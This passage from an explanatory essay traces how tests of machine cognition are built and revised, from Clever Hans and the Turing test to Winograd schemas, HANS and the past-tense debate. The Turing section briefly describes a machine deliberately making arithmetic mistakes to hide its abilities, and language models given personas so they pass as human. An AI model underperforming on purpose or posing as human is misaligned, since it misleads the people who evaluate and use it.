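# How tests of machine cognition are designed and revised as theories develop

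## What a test of machine cognition has to show

A test of machine cognition is a task or set of tasks that researchers give a computer system to find out whether it has a mental capacity, such as reasoning, command of grammar, or the ability to track what another person believes. Such tests date back at least to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by its conversation. Researchers have since replaced many tests, sometimes because machines passed them without seeming to use the capacity being tested, and sometimes because a new theory offered another explanation for the pass. People still disagree about whether replacing tests this way is normal science or a refusal to concede that machines have these capacities.

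Psychologists who study infants and animals also cannot ask their subjects how they arrived at an answer, and they have had a century to develop methods for dealing with this. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell urges AI researchers to borrow those methods and includes a horse among her cases.

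### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, was showing visitors a horse named Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. He also gave the factors of 28, spelled words using a table of numbered letters, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained in *Clever Hans* (1911) that fraud was hard to believe because von Osten took no fee and the horse also answered other people when von Osten was away.

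That September thirteen men, among them a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the horse. They set out to determine only whether the questioner was giving Hans intentional signals. On 12 September they reported that they had found none and that they could also exclude unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". They recommended a serious investigation and took no position on whether Hans could think. Many people read the report as saying that he could, and the misreading has lasted. Mitchell, relying on a later history, also writes that the 1904 inquiry declared the abilities genuine.

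Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, ran the experiments that followed, beginning with questioners who did not know the answer. When he showed Hans number cards that nobody else could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when Pfungst repeated them with the answers known.

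Next Pfungst used large blinders to keep Hans from seeing the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials where he could see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 where he certainly could not. Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten instead of the horse. The questioner leaned forward slightly after posing a problem, then jerked his head up very slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped. Pfungst learned to make the movement deliberately and could then get any answer from Hans without asking a question.

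Von Osten blamed the failures on Hans's moods, and also said that Hans lost respect for questioners when he sensed that they did not know the answer. Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not, so a bad mood should have spoiled both kinds. Lost respect is harder to rule out, because it would produce the same pattern on the number cards as the hidden cue. But it does not explain why Hans failed when he wore blinders and the questioner knew the answer.

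### Benchmarks, hypotheses and language models

Most of the scores that AI companies publish come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems. An arithmetic benchmark would have correctly ranked Hans above other horses at giving right answers. But it would have had little construct validity, the psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the capacity it claims to measure. To test a hypothesis about how Hans produced his answers, Pfungst needed a control condition, a changed version of the task on which one explanation predicts a pass and a rival explanation predicts a failure.

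In recent years most of the machines under test have been language models. A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence, so researchers can compare two sentences without asking the model a question. To write, the model selects a token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, the training data, by adjusting its internal settings so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. They usually train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. Between input and output, the model computes long lists of numbers called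 internal activations, which researchers with access to the model can record and alter.

A system built this way can reach right answers in ways a horse could not. Its training data may contain the test items or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination. Even without copies, the model may piece an answer together from similar questions and answers. Mitchell calls this "approximate retrieval", a term borrowed from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. The items may also share an accidental pattern. If the correct option in a multiple-choice test tends to be the longest, a system can score well by picking long options. A shortcut is any way to reach the right answer without using the capacity being tested.

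Mitchell's own work with Martha Lewis gives an example of a control condition for machines. A 2023 paper had reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, matched or nearly matched people on analogy problems and beat them on most of the benchmarks. In one kind of problem, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver has to say what *pqrs* changes to. Mitchell and Lewis posed the same problems with a shuffled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. This is what one would expect if the models depended on familiar strings of letters, since a system that used the general idea of "the next one in the sequence" should cope with the change. A defender of the models could still argue that they had trouble keeping track of a strange alphabet rather than making analogies.

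### What follows from a pass or a failure

That defence is an instance of a general problem, which the French physicist Pierre Duhem described early in the twentieth century. A hypothesis never predicts an observation by itself. It does so only together with auxiliary assumptions, other things that must hold for the result to bear on it:

(*H* and *A*₁ and *A*₂ and … *A*ₙ) implies *O*.

If *O* fails to appear, we can infer that something on the left is false, but not which part. When a language model fails an item, it may lack the capacity, but the instructions may also have been ambiguous, or the scoring program may have rejected a correct answer because of its format. A pass is also inconclusive, because some other hypothesis may imply *O* too.

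Taken alone, Duhem's point would let anyone defend any theory indefinitely. The psychologist Paul Meehl, drawing on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, tried to say when such a defense is legitimate. According to a 2025 summary of Meehl's *Appraising and Amending Theories*, the theory must already have made precise and unexpected predictions. Researchers may then change its secondary parts, provided that the changes derive from the theory's core and lead to something new to test.

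Von Osten once met part of this standard. He believed that Hans could hear a questioner's silent inner speech, so he predicted that the horse would fail if the sound was blocked, and he tested this himself. Hans answered wrongly in 95% of 20 trials with the supposed sound blocked, and correctly in all 28 trials with it unblocked. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans also answered correctly in the blocked condition, even when Pfungst did not pose the question in his head. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Because von Osten expected the horse to fail, he may well have moved his head at the wrong moment.

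Passing a test is weaker evidence of a capacity the more often systems using a shortcut would also pass. Suppose a researcher thinks a system is equally likely to have the capacity or to use a shortcut. Systems with the capacity pass 90% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes, and systems using the shortcut pass 80% of the time. Among 100 systems of each kind, 90 with the capacity and 80 with the shortcut would pass, so a system that passes has a 90/170, or about 53%, chance of having the capacity. If the researcher adds a control on which the shortcut succeeds only 20% of the time, only 20 of the shortcut systems would pass, and the probability rises to 90/110, or about 82%.

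| Test | Pass rate with the capacity | Pass rate with the shortcut | Belief in the capacity after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the control | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| With the control | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, which is 1.125 without the control and 4.5 with it. Thirteen independent passes on the uncontrolled test would provide about as much evidence as one pass on the controlled test. Items in a single benchmark are seldom independent, since a shortcut that works on one tends to work on the rest. The calculation also assumes that somebody has thought of the shortcut, which may not be true in real research. The 1904 commission excluded every signal that its circus manager knew to look for, but he missed the real one because it was too small for him to see.

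### Resolution and discriminating power

People who ask for a more "sensitive" test may want higher resolution or greater discriminating power. Resolution is how small a difference in ability a test can detect, and it depends largely on the number of items. Discriminating power is how well a test distinguishes between rival explanations of the same behaviour. The psychologist Steven Pinker's 2022 call for "more sensitive instruments and more clever empirical tests" covers both.

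A test's precision is separate from its ability to distinguish between explanations. Ten thousand more sums, all put to Hans by people who knew the answers, would have measured his success rate very precisely without showing whether he was thinking. Pfungst's test with a counting frame had only eight trials of each kind, too few for a precise measurement. But Hans got all eight right when the questioner could see the balls and all eight wrong when the questioner could not, which was enough to separate counting from cue-reading.

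Poor equipment can leave a test unable to distinguish between explanations without anyone noticing. Von Osten at first allowed only small blinders on the horse Hans, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual cue.

Meehl (1967) argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that better resolution can even make a test easier to pass. A theory in physics typically predicts a number, so better instruments narrow the range of results consistent with the theory. A theory in psychology typically predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Two groups are almost never exactly equal on anything, so a precise enough study will find some difference, and a worthless theory has about an even chance of predicting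 its direction correctly. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota, covering 45 variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, and 91% of the pairs of variables had a statistically significant association. In the terms of the example above, a successful prediction that a worthless theory would get right half the time can raise belief in a theory from 50% to at most 67%.

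The same thing happens when a machine only has to score "better than chance". Suppose a system scores 52% on a test with two options per item, where guessing gives 50%. The standard error, the typical size of the random variation in a score, is √(0.5 × 0.5/*n*) for *n* items. With 100 items it is 5 percentage points, so the score is an unremarkable 0.4 standard errors above chance. With 10,000 items it is half a point, so the same score is 4 standard errors above chance, and a paper can report a highly significant result. But the system could easily have gained those two points from a faint regularity in the wording of the items.

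If a theory predicts a score of exactly 90%, any result from about 84% to 96% is compatible with it on a test of 100 items. With 10,000 items, the range shrinks to between 89.4% and 90.6%, and few wrong theories would pass. Meehl (1990) distinguished strong theories, which a significant deviation from the prediction endangers, from weak ones, which a significant difference supports. Theories of machine cognition are mostly weak in this sense. In *Rationality in Psychological Research*, Serlin and Lapsley (1985) proposed a partial remedy called the "good-enough principle", under which researchers decide beforehand how large a difference has to be before it counts. If the bar is 60%, a true score of 52% is a failure no matter how many items the test has.

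### Competence and performance

Failures need the same scrutiny as passes. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is having a capacity, from performance, which is showing it in a particular test. In the standard example, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy once a cloth covers it, and he concluded that they do not understand that the toy still exists. But searching also requires remembering the toy and coordinating several movements, and young infants may be bad at both. Later researchers instead measured how long infants looked at a scene. Five-month-olds looked longer when a screen appeared to swing through the space where a hidden box stood, which suggests that they expected the box to be there.

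Piaget's test requires memory and coordination, which are not part of the capacity he wanted to measure. Such requirements are called auxiliary task demands, and language models face them too. Mitchell cites a 2024 paper by Hu and Frank on small models that assigned higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, but did badly when asked to judge whether a sentence was grammatical.

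The distinction between having a capacity and showing it can be abused, because any failure can be explained by saying that the subject has the capacity but could not show it. Von Osten made a similar claim about his horse. Piaget's critics had a better claim because they removed the task demand they blamed for infants' failures and got a different result. Their new measure, how long infants look at a scene, then needed its own controls, since infants may look longer for reasons unrelated to hidden objects.

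### Seventeen years of helpers and hinderers

One dispute about infants shows how long this kind of correction can take, even in an experienced field. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues published an experiment in which infants watched a puppet show. A wooden circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill and slid back. In one episode a triangle pushed it up to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. The infants could then reach for either the triangle or the square, and nearly all of them chose the helper. In control versions designed to test simpler explanations, such as that infants like upward motion, the infants showed no clear preference. The researchers concluded that infants as young as six months judge individuals by how they treat others.

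Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that those controls had missed a difference between the episodes. The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top with the helper's aid, but it never bounced in the episodes with the hinderer. In 2012 they varied when the climber bounced. Infants preferred the helper when the climber bounced at the top and the hinderer when it bounced at the bottom. When it bounced in both episodes, their choices split evenly. Infants' choices in the original show could therefore have reflected either social judgement or a liking for bouncing.

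Hamlin made a Duhemian reply in 2015, challenging an assumption behind Scarf's experiment. According to Mitchell, she presented new experiments indicating that Scarf's puppets differed from hers in small ways that may have kept infants from seeing that the climber was trying to get anywhere. Infants who didn't see that goal could not see another puppet's action as help. This was a legitimate amendment because it identified the faulty assumption and supported the diagnosis with new data.

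A more precise test came in 2024, when *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reported a preregistered replication by Lucca and colleagues, run in 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and kept 567 in the analysis. In the social version of the show, 49.34% chose the helper. With a few hundred infants the standard error is around three points, so the study would very probably have detected a preference as large as the one found in 2007 if these infants had it. The result does little to support the bouncing explanation, since a figure near 50% leaves no preference to explain. A defender of the original claim could still question the exclusion of 451 infants or some feature of the standardised show, but would need another experiment to support the objection.

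Mitchell regards this sort of exchange as normal in developmental psychology and rare in AI, where conference reviewers tend to dismiss replications as "incremental". Replication is also harder in practice with language models than with infants. The infants tested in 2024 were the same kind of subject as those tested in 2007, and they had no knowledge of the earlier study. Developers replace a language model within months, and its successor's training data may well include the published test, the criticism of it and the reply.

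## 1950–2020: the imitation game and the Winograd sentences

### Turing's game

The horse Hans could read the answer from his questioner's posture. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the interrogator sits in another room and exchanges typed messages, so neither side can pick up clues from the other's posture or tone of voice. Turing started from a game for three people, in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. He then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, a man plays the woman's part. Most people now take the Turing test to be a contest in which a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

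Turing wanted the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He rejected defining "think" by its ordinary use, because an opinion poll could then answer the question, which he found absurd. The game has a definite outcome and lets the interrogator raise almost any subject, without penalising a machine for lacking a human body.

One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and replies 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but elsewhere he writes that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would expose it. The game therefore rewards a machine for seeming human, even when that means hiding its abilities.

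Turing's paper committed him to less than behaviourism, the theory that having a mind consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways, though many philosophers have read it as behaviourist. He accepted that a machine might think in a very unhuman way and lose the game, so he did not make passing a requirement for thinking. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing said that asking whether a machine could pass was not the same as asking whether machines think, but was near enough for the purpose.

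Turing assumed that conversation is good evidence of thought, since people accept it as evidence from each other. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, had argued that a machine would have to write a sonnet out of real feeling before it could equal a brain. Turing replied that, by that standard, nobody could know that anyone else thinks. He compared the imitation game to an oral examination, in which follow-up questions catch out a student who has learned the answers by rote, and would also catch out a machine that merely played back a recorded sonnet.

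### Block's lookup machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that could pass the imitation game by playing back recorded replies. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the idea in 1956, but Block worked it out in full.

Block first addressed the problem that human judges can be wrong. Some might reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical, and others might accept a mindless one. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitates a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning them into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge and considered a stronger version of the test, in which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to give sensible replies to anything anyone might type.

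Two people could type only a finite, though enormous, number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose that a very large team picks out all the ones in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores them. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds one that begins A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence. The machine will answer sensibly for an hour whatever the interrogator types, yet in Block's words it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the team did all the thinking beforehand.

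Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He compared the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but anyone who learns his method stops crediting him with the moves. Block accepted that Martians could be intelligent even if their psychology were quite different from ours. To make his argument, he needed only one mechanism that produces the right behaviour without intelligence.

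### Whether the table could exist

Block himself raised the obvious objection that the machine could not be built. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, the machine has to draw on about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence, because such a definition has to hold in every conceivable case.

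The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepted this but thought it mattered little to anyone testing a real machine, because the table would be too large to store. English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word, and each extra bit doubles the number of conversations to be stored, so a table of *N* bits can cover a conversation of only about log₂ *N* bits. Physicists put the information capacity of the universe at no more than about 10¹²⁰ bits. Even with Shieber's more generous limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits, the table could cover only about 140 words, less than a minute of speech.

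He later allowed for the speed of light, since a machine must retrieve its stored answer in time to reply. In his calculations for *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), this cut the limit to about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit would be less than 6 seconds. Errors in the physics would change the result little. Without the light-speed correction, a universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds.

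These times assume speech, however, and people type more slowly than they talk. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran typed games with a five-minute limit, and the median game had eight messages. If each message had ten words, the conversation would have 80 words, which is within Shieber's 140-word limit. The table also needs separate branches only for the interrogator's words, since its own replies are fixed. The interrogator's forty words come to 200 bits, which requires about 10⁶⁰ entries. Even with one bit per entry, stored at a terabit per cubic centimetre, the table would be as large as a million billion suns. So the absolute limit does not rule out a lookup machine for a test this short, but nobody could build one.

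McDermott instead attacked Block's intuition about the toaster. Programmers often speed up a program by computing its results in advance and storing them. If cognitive science one day produced a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into Block's table without any team of writers. McDermott argued that anyone who accepted that the original program thinks would have to accept that the converted version does too. This is less persuasive than the argument from size, because one can as easily say that the thinking took place during the conversion.

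The table would have to be so large that no real system can pass the test by looking up whole conversations, but this rules out only one shortcut. Shieber also had to assume that anything able to converse sensibly without such a table is intelligent, which a sceptic can reject. Block himself suggested combining a smaller table with ELIZA's tricks. A language model is different again, because it stores far less than the table would need but has learned from an immense amount of human writing.

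### GPT-4.5 against real people

Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Jones and Bergen kept his five-minute limit and three-player format. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 usable games. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen, then chose which one seemed human. The programs paused before each message to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type.

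The researchers told some of the models only that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. Other models also received the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, leaves out full stops and mostly replies in fewer than five words. The researchers told these models not to pretend to know about many subjects.

| System | Chosen as the human, with the persona | Chosen as the human, without it |
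|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not tested | 23% |

A machine passes if interrogators cannot tell it from a person, which would also happen if they guessed at random. ELIZA was included to check for this. Interrogators easily told ELIZA from the person, so they were not simply guessing. GPT-4.5 with the persona passed in both groups. Even when GPT-4.5 played without the persona, interrogators picked out the real person in only 64% of games, which is below Turing's 70%.

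A score of 73% is odd, though, if the criterion is that interrogators can't tell the machine from the human. Interrogators who noticed no difference would have been wrong half the time. These interrogators noticed a difference but misinterpreted it, so reversing their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time.

The persona's effect suggests that interrogators were responding to the witness's manner more than its intelligence. GPT-4.5 was presumably no more intelligent with the persona than without it, but a page of instructions doubled its score. Without those instructions, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although it could write essays and programs and ELIZA could only rearrange phrases. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would never be so rude. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and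 made small talk in 61%. Those who took a gap in a witness's knowledge as a sign of humanity tended to be right.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly measure intelligence. They argue that the model did not pass by style alone, because it had to seem more human than an actual person in each game. This argument is not strong, because a model can win that comparison on style if interrogators judge by style. They argue more convincingly that adopting a persona on request and keeping it up for five minutes with a stranger is an ability that ELIZA lacked.

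The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, goes further and makes the result depend almost entirely on the judge. He compares the test to a cooking competition, where the winner depends on the judges' tastes as well as the food. In his view there is no single Turing test, and a system that satisfies "credulous" judges in friendly conversation may fail with "incredulous" experts who probe for weaknesses. He thinks that whether people treat a language model as intelligent matters more than whether it really is. But if he is right, passing is weak evidence of which mechanism produced the answers, which was Block's complaint.

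Others would drop the comparison with people altogether. In August 2026, José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues argued in *Science* for "next Turing tests", according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, a Cambridge research centre. These would assess whether a system's strengths suit a particular role, whether working with it makes people more capable, and whether its use benefits society. The results would be useful to know before deploying a system but wouldn't show whether it can reason, so the proposal changes the question much as Turing's did.

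### Winograd's pronouns

Long before GPT-4.5, the computer scientist Hector Levesque had objected that the imitation game rewards deception and leaves too much to the judge. In 2011 he proposed a test with fixed answers, which he developed with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). They named it after Terry Winograd, who had used a sentence of this kind in 1972. Their best-known example is a pair:

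- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *big*.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *small*.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. Each sentence is in effect a control for the other, because the two have the same grammar and the same nouns in the same order. A program that relies only on these will choose the same noun both times and get exactly one right. To get both right, a program seems to need to know that a thing must be smaller than its container.

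The pairing does not stop every shortcut. Levesque and his colleagues warned against sentences like the one where a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. A program could answer that one by associating racecars with speed, so they wanted items that word association would not solve. This required the auxiliary assumption that they could recognise such items by inspection.

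At a contest in 2016 the best entry scored 58%, below the 90% required for the prize. Language models then made rapid progress with a method that involves no explicit reasoning about the objects described. A program replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and chooses the version the model gives the higher probability. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 reached about 71% on the standard set of 273 sentences.

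*WinoGrande*, published the same year, introduced a harder test. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues paid online workers to write about 44,000 problems, then removed those with statistical giveaways. They used RoBERTa, a language model, to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the data and tested them on the rest. If the classifiers usually got an item right, the researchers took this as a sign of a giveaway and deleted it, then repeated the process. About 12,000 items remained. The best model scored 79% on the new test, compared with 94% for people. But after training on WinoGrande, RoBERTa reached the 90% mark on Levesque's original sentences. The researchers warned that scores like this probably overstated what the models could do.

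Their filter improved on human inspection by replacing it with a measurement. But it can only find giveaways that simple classifiers can detect in RoBERTa's embeddings, and it may also delete items that are easy for legitimate reasons. Because it assesses sentences one at a time, it can keep one member of a pair and delete the other, which removes the control Levesque built in.

Davis and Morgenstern later wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Vid Kocijan and others, accepting that machines had beaten the test but not that the machines had acquired common sense. The winning system had trained on thousands of similar puzzles, although the test was supposed to require broad knowledge of the world. Critics could object that Davis and Morgenstern had helped to set the original standard and changed it once machines met it. A defender of the models can also fairly reply that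 a system which gets both trophy sentences right has learned something about size and fit, whatever the source of that knowledge, though the score cannot show how far it extends.

### HANS

Filtering removes items that a system might answer by a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen instead named three shortcuts and wrote items on which each would fail. They studied natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true if the premise is. BERT, a language model from Google, scored about 84% on MNLI, the standard benchmark for this task. McCoy and his colleagues suspected that models were using heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work.

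| Heuristic | What the system accepts | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause within the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

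The HANS test, named after the horse Clever Hans, has 30,000 items made by filling sentence templates with different words. The heuristic gives the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the other half. BERT and three other models trained on MNLI got nearly all of the first half right. On the second half they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%.

A model that was guessing would have scored near 50%, so models that scored this far below chance must have been applying something close to the suspected rules. Testing on MNLI could not reveal this, because the heuristics seldom give the wrong answer on its sentences.

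McCoy and his colleagues then added items like those in HANS to the training data, and the models improved greatly. This suggests that the models could learn the distinctions but that training on MNLI had barely required them to. The result also meant that a later model could do well on HANS because it had trained on HANS's templates.

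## 1986–2025: rules against associations, from the past tense to new commands

McCoy and his colleagues could write the HANS items because they knew in advance how a system using each heuristic would answer. Since the 1980s, psychologists and linguists have derived such predictions from two general theories of the mind. According to the symbolic theory, thinking is applying rules to symbols, as a computer program does, and a speaker says *walked* by applying a rule that adds *-ed* to any verb. According to connectionism, thinking rests on associations that a network of simple units learns from examples, and the speaker says *walked* because *walk* resembles *talk* and many other verbs. Both theories predict *walked*, so researchers had to look for cases where the predictions differ.

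### The 1986 network

Children learning English seem to acquire the past tense in three stages. At first they use a few common verbs, mostly irregular, and correctly say *came*, *went* and *took*. Later they know many more verbs, mostly regular, and begin to say *comed* or *camed*. Finally they return to *came* and keep *-ed* for new verbs. Jean Berko showed in 1958 that children also inflect invented words. A child who accepts *rick* as a verb will say that somebody *ricked* yesterday. She can't have memorised a word she has never heard, so many researchers took this as evidence of a rule.

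In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a network that learned the past tense in stages similar to children's without containing a rule. They compared it to a honeycomb, whose cells form a regular pattern because balls of wax press against each other, although the wax contains no rule for the pattern.

The network has a layer of input units for the sounds of the verb's stem and a layer of output units for the sounds of its past tense. Every input unit has a connection to every output unit. Each output unit *i* adds up the weights, or strengths, of its connections from the input units that are on:

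net*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *aⱼwᵢⱼ*

Here *aⱼ* is 1 if input unit *j* is on and 0 if it is off, and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the connection between them. The further this sum rises above the unit's threshold θ*ᵢ*, the more likely the unit is to switch on:

*P*(unit *i* is on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net*ᵢ* − θ*ᵢ*)/*T*))

*T* controls how random the response is. All the weights start at zero. After each verb, the program compares every output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit was off and should have been on, the program adds 1 to the unit's weights from the active inputs and lowers its threshold by 1. If the unit was on and should have been off, it does the reverse.

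Rumelhart and McClelland showed what this procedure does on a toy network with eight inputs and eight outputs. Each pattern switches on three inputs: one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The output should keep the first two and swap 7 and 8, so that 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. One of the 18 possible patterns, 1-4-7, is an exception and should stay the same. They first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, after which each output unit was right close to 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all 18. After ten rounds the network was treating the exception as regular, the equivalent of producing *comed*. After 500 rounds it got nearly everything right, including the exception. Training on the regular patterns had shifted the shared weights towards the rule, and the network got the exception right only once it had almost stopped making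 other mistakes.

The full simulation used 506 real verbs, 98 of them irregular. It started with ten very common verbs, mostly irregular, then added 410 others. Rumelhart and McClelland held back the remaining 86, which were rarer, to test the network. On the regular verbs among these, it got about nine in ten of the sound features right, though a word can still be wrong when most of its features are right.

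### Pinker and Prince's objections

Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a critique of the network in 1988. Scoring whole words, they estimated that it ranked the correct past tense highest for only about 67% of verbs, according to Kirov and Cotterell's *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018).

Some of its errors were also unlike those people make. For *mail* it produced *membled*. It turned *ping* into *pang*, whereas people are more likely to make an irregular verb regular than the other way round. It also turned *eat* into *ated*, but this example is less decisive, since Rumelhart and McClelland had cited a study in which older children often said *wented*. Pinker attributed such forms to children mistaking *ate* or *went* for the stem and correctly applying the rule to the wrong word.

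Other objections concerned how the network represented words. It broke each one into overlapping triples of sounds, so *cat* became start-c-a, c-a-t and a-t-end. *Slit* and *silt* have no triples in common, so the network treated them as unrelated. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight", but the two words contain the same set of triples, and the network could not have told them apart. It could also have learned to reverse every word, turning *brag* into *garb*, as easily as it learned real English, though no language does this. Researchers later trained language models on artificial languages with similarly unnatural rules to test whether these languages were harder to learn.

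Pinker and Prince also argued that the three stages came from the order of training. The network began to produce the equivalent of *comed* when Rumelhart and McClelland suddenly gave it hundreds of mostly regular verbs. The proportion of regular verbs in the speech children hear, however, stays about the same.

Pinker and Prince proposed two mechanisms in place of the network. A rule handles regular verbs, while memory stores the irregular ones and occasionally extends their patterns by analogy, as when people accept *splang* as the past tense of an invented verb *spling*. Pinker and Prince also predicted that any network without symbols would fail in similar ways.

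The two theories also differed about human learners. A rule that applies to every verb should work the same way regardless of the verb's sound or meaning, and supporters of the rule theory often supposed that children acquire the rule suddenly. A network should learn gradually and respond to both sound and meaning. McClelland and Patterson report that observations of people favour the network on all these points, though McClelland was not a neutral judge. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear which side had won.

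### Near-perfect accuracy

Kirov and Cotterell tested Pinker and Prince's prediction on the encoder-decoder, a newer kind of network that engineers had developed for translation. It reads a stem one sound at a time, builds an internal representation, and then writes out the past tense one sound at a time. It keeps track of the order of sounds, so it doesn't need triples. They trained it on about 80% of 4,039 English verbs and tested it on some of the rest. They compared it with a program by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that finds rules in examples and scores each rule for reliability.

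| Verbs | Encoder-decoder network | Rule-finding program |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| New, regular | 98.9% | 100% |
| New, irregular | 28.6% | 0% |
| New, all | 95.1% | 94.5% |

The 28.6% score on new irregular verbs is reasonable, since a person who had never met *throw* would probably say *throwed*. All the network's mistakes on these verbs were of this kind, and it made no errors like *ated*. Kirov and Cotterell also kept the training set the same throughout. They saw no general dip in performance like the one reported in children, but the network did waver on individual verbs. For example, it alternated between *clinged* and *clung* before settling on *clung*.

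This result disproves the claim that a network without symbols cannot learn the English past tense, but it leaves open whether people learn it the same way. The rule-finding program works on the opposite principle, yet it scored within a percentage point of the network on new verbs. Accuracy could therefore no longer separate the theories, even though the test could detect small differences in it.

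### Invented verbs and human disagreement

In 2003, Albright and Hayes asked people for the past tenses of invented verbs such as *rife* and *scride*. Most people said *rifed*, but some said *rofe*, and the proportions varied from verb to verb. Because invented verbs have no correct past tense, a theory of how people form the past tense should predict those proportions.

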